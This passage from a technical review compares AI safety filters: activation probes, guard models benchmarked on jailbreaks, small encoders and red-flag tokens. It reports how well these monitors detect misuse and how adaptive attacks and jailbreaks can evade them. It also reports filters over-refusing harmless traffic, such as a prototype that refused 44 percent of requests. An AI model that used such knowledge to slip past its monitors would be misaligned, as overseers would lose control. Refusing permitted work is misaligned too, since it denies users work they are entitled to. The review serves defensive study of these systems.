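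Google uses the results of that work to detect cyber misuse in Gemini. The probes performed about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the 8 percent of cases the probes were least certain about to Flash lowered the error further, although the error bars are wide. Anthropic argues that attackers find it harder to manipulate a model's activations than its output, but Kramár and colleagues say their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

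The newest results come from the AI company Reflection AI. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small recurrent network, on the activations of the company's Beam model. The probe detected 93.1 percent of harmful passages in records of AI agents at work, while Kimi K3, a separate language model that read the text, detected 72.7 percent. The probe reduced output speed by only 0.6 percent when it ran on its own graphics processor.

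The comparison gives the probe an advantage, because a language model labelled the training and test passages by the same procedure, and only the probe learned from those labels. The threshold also allowed false alarms on up to 5 percent of harmless records. These records were chosen to be difficult, but 5 percent is still a hundred times the refusal rate that Anthropic reports for ordinary traffic.

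### Guard models in an outside comparison

Anthropic does not offer its classifiers as a separate product, so outsiders cannot easily compare them with other filters. In *BELLS-O*, a project of the French safety organisation CeSIA and the research programme SPAR, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) made the broadest recent comparison of filters that anyone can use. None of the three researchers sells filters. They tested 33 systems, including both specialised filters and general-purpose language models asked to judge a text. The table shows some of their results.

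| Test | Filter | Kind | Harmful texts caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Prompts | gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Answers | Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| Answers | GPT-5.2 | General | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.4 | General | 86.4% | 12.5% |
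| Jailbreaks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 77.7% | 14.4% |

On plain prompts and answers, the best specialised filters matched the best general models and were typically about five times as fast. On jailbreaks, the specialised detectors often flagged harmless requests written in a jailbreak format. Waibl and colleagues count these as errors because the requests are harmless, but an operator who wants to block the format regardless of content might disagree.

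The near-zero false-positive rates are less impressive than they look because they come from only 300 harmless prompts, all of them clear-cut. A filter that wrongly flags 1 percent of such prompts would still flag none in a sample of 300 about one time in twenty.

Results also depend heavily on the kind of harm. In *SafePro* (2026), a benchmark of unsafe instructions to AI agents doing professional work, the same Qwen3Guard model caught only 10.9 percent. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a policy written by the operator, caught 50.5 percent. *SafePro* gave it a policy that matched the benchmark's own definition of unsafe. The gap can't be credited to the custom policy alone, because gpt-oss-safeguard is also a larger model and reasons before answering.

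### Small encoders

Na's small encoder, described earlier, matched guards that write out their reasoning. In a more controlled test, Na trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter language model with and without written reasoning. Average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without, so writing it out took more computation but didn't improve F1.

In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), Jeon, Medler and colleagues at the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers compared encoders with larger judges on answers from four current language models. They fine-tuned Ettin encoders on the majority vote of seven automated judges. The Ettin family, described in *Ettin* (2025), pairs encoders with left-to-right models trained on the same data.

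| Classifier | F1 | Harmful answers missed | Share of all answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate judge (prompted language model) | 0.767 | 20.8% | 5.1% |
| Ettin, 150 million parameters | 0.547 | 42.2% | 4.8% |
| Ettin, 400 million parameters | 0.449 | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion parameters | 0.385 | 65.8% | 3.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.309 | 55.3% | 9.1% |

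Both encoders had a higher F1 than both versions of Llama Guard. The smaller encoder was also faster than Llama Guard 4, by a margin too large for most flaws in the test to explain. It processed up to 187 times as many texts per second, with a typical delay of 3.6 milliseconds instead of 718.

The accuracy figures are much less reliable. The seven judges often disagreed about the training examples, so the encoders learned from noisy labels. Jeon and colleagues also say that the test labels describe the prompts, not the answers, in which case a polite refusal of a harmful request would count as harmful. Yet their figures imply only about 5 percent of the test examples were labeled harmful, which is surprisingly few for sets made up largely of harmful requests. The best judge also had an advantage, since its instructions come from one of the two benchmarks that supplied the labels.

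The encoders received only the last question and answer, and the smaller one missed about half of the harmful answers when attackers spread a request over several turns. The larger one missed 11.6 percent of these answers but flagged far more text overall. Jeon and colleagues recommend using encoders as a first stage and larger models for difficult cases, much like Anthropic's eventual design.

### Red-flag tokens

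A filter can also be part of the language model it checks. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) added a special token to a model's vocabulary and trained the model to produce it when its answer is harmful or about to become harmful. They describe this as "fundamentally generative rather than discriminative", because the token is part of the model's output and the model reads the token as it continues its answer.

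The method is discriminative in the sense of Bayes' rule, because the main term of its loss is −log P(flag token | prompt and answer so far), summed over positions in harmful answers. The flag token acts as a label, like the word "unsafe" in Llama Guard, but it can appear anywhere in the answer.

Unlike a normal classifier, the method trains on harmless text without a "safe" label. A second term in the training loss keeps the model's predictions on that text close to those of the original model, which gave the flag token very little probability. In use, the filter flags text when the token's probability exceeds a threshold of 0.01 or 0.001, depending on the model, even if the token is never generated. At the lower threshold, a probability of 0.002 counts as a detection, so an operator can't read it as a 0.2 percent chance of harm.

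### Why developers train filters directly

Developers usually compare their filters with prompted language models or larger classifiers, and seldom with filters that use Bayes' rule. Sharma and colleagues say they fine-tune their classifiers to fix weaknesses systematically and reduce computation. Jeon and colleagues argue that judging safety is a task of understanding text, not writing it, and Na argues that it is a choice among a few fixed labels. These are reasons to prefer one discriminative design over another. Developers' reasons for not using class-conditional language models mostly have to be inferred.

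Synthetic data is a likely reason that developers choose discriminative filters, because it removes the shortage of labels that would favour a generative classifier. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists 1.19 million training examples for Qwen3Guard and 2.80 million for YuFeng-XGuard, another guard model. In the experiments described earlier, discriminative classifiers usually caught up with generative ones after far fewer examples. But developers could train a generative filter on the same synthetic data just as easily, so plentiful data weakens the case for the generative approach but is not evidence against it.

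Synthetic text also has a distinctive style. A small Mistral model scored about 97 percent in an early run of *BELLS-O*, which used synthetic examples written by another Mistral model. Its score fell to 94 percent after the researchers had those examples paraphrased, while other filters' scores barely changed. If only the harmful examples came from a language model, either kind of filter could mistake that style for evidence of harm. As far as the published work shows, nobody has tested which kind this would affect more.

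Developers cite changing policies as a reason for training filters directly. Anthropic can rewrite the constitution, generate new examples and retrain, and Sharma and colleagues say this let them respond quickly to weaknesses. This supports using synthetic data more than it supports direct training. When a company moves a topic from permitted to forbidden, generative and discriminative filters both need retraining, and a generative filter has to update its models of both classes. Guards that read a policy at run time avoid retraining, but they depend on a model that can follow instructions, which is easier to get from an ordinary chat model than from a pair of class-conditional models.

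Speed is probably the strongest reason that developers of large services avoid screening all traffic with class-conditional filters. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, written in partnership with NVIDIA, calls a guard "a tax on every request", since it makes users wait without giving them a feature they asked for. A class-conditional filter that runs two passes of a 4-billion-parameter model would use about 42,000 times as much computation per token as the probe described above. Such a filter could still serve as a second stage that sees 5 percent of traffic, and the objection doesn't apply to a generative classifier fitted to activations.

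The breadth of harmless text may also matter, though this is the most speculative of the four reasons. A generative classifier's model of harmless text must assign sensible probabilities to poems, tax questions, computer code and chemistry homework in many languages. A discriminative classifier mainly needs to learn the boundary between harmless and harmful text. Errors shared by the generative classifier's harmless-text and harmful-text models would cancel, but the two models are less likely to share errors on chemistry homework, because that is where their training texts differ most.

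Discriminative filters also have trouble with harmless text. Anthropic's prototype refused 44 percent of traffic. An improved version for the same kinds of weapons refused about 1.7 percent, after changes that included a much longer list of harmless topics, new thresholds and more augmentation. Sharma and colleagues also found that leaving out the rules about harmless content made the classifiers less robust to jailbreaks. Developers who train a filter directly don't have to model all harmless text, but they still have to collect or generate a lot of it.
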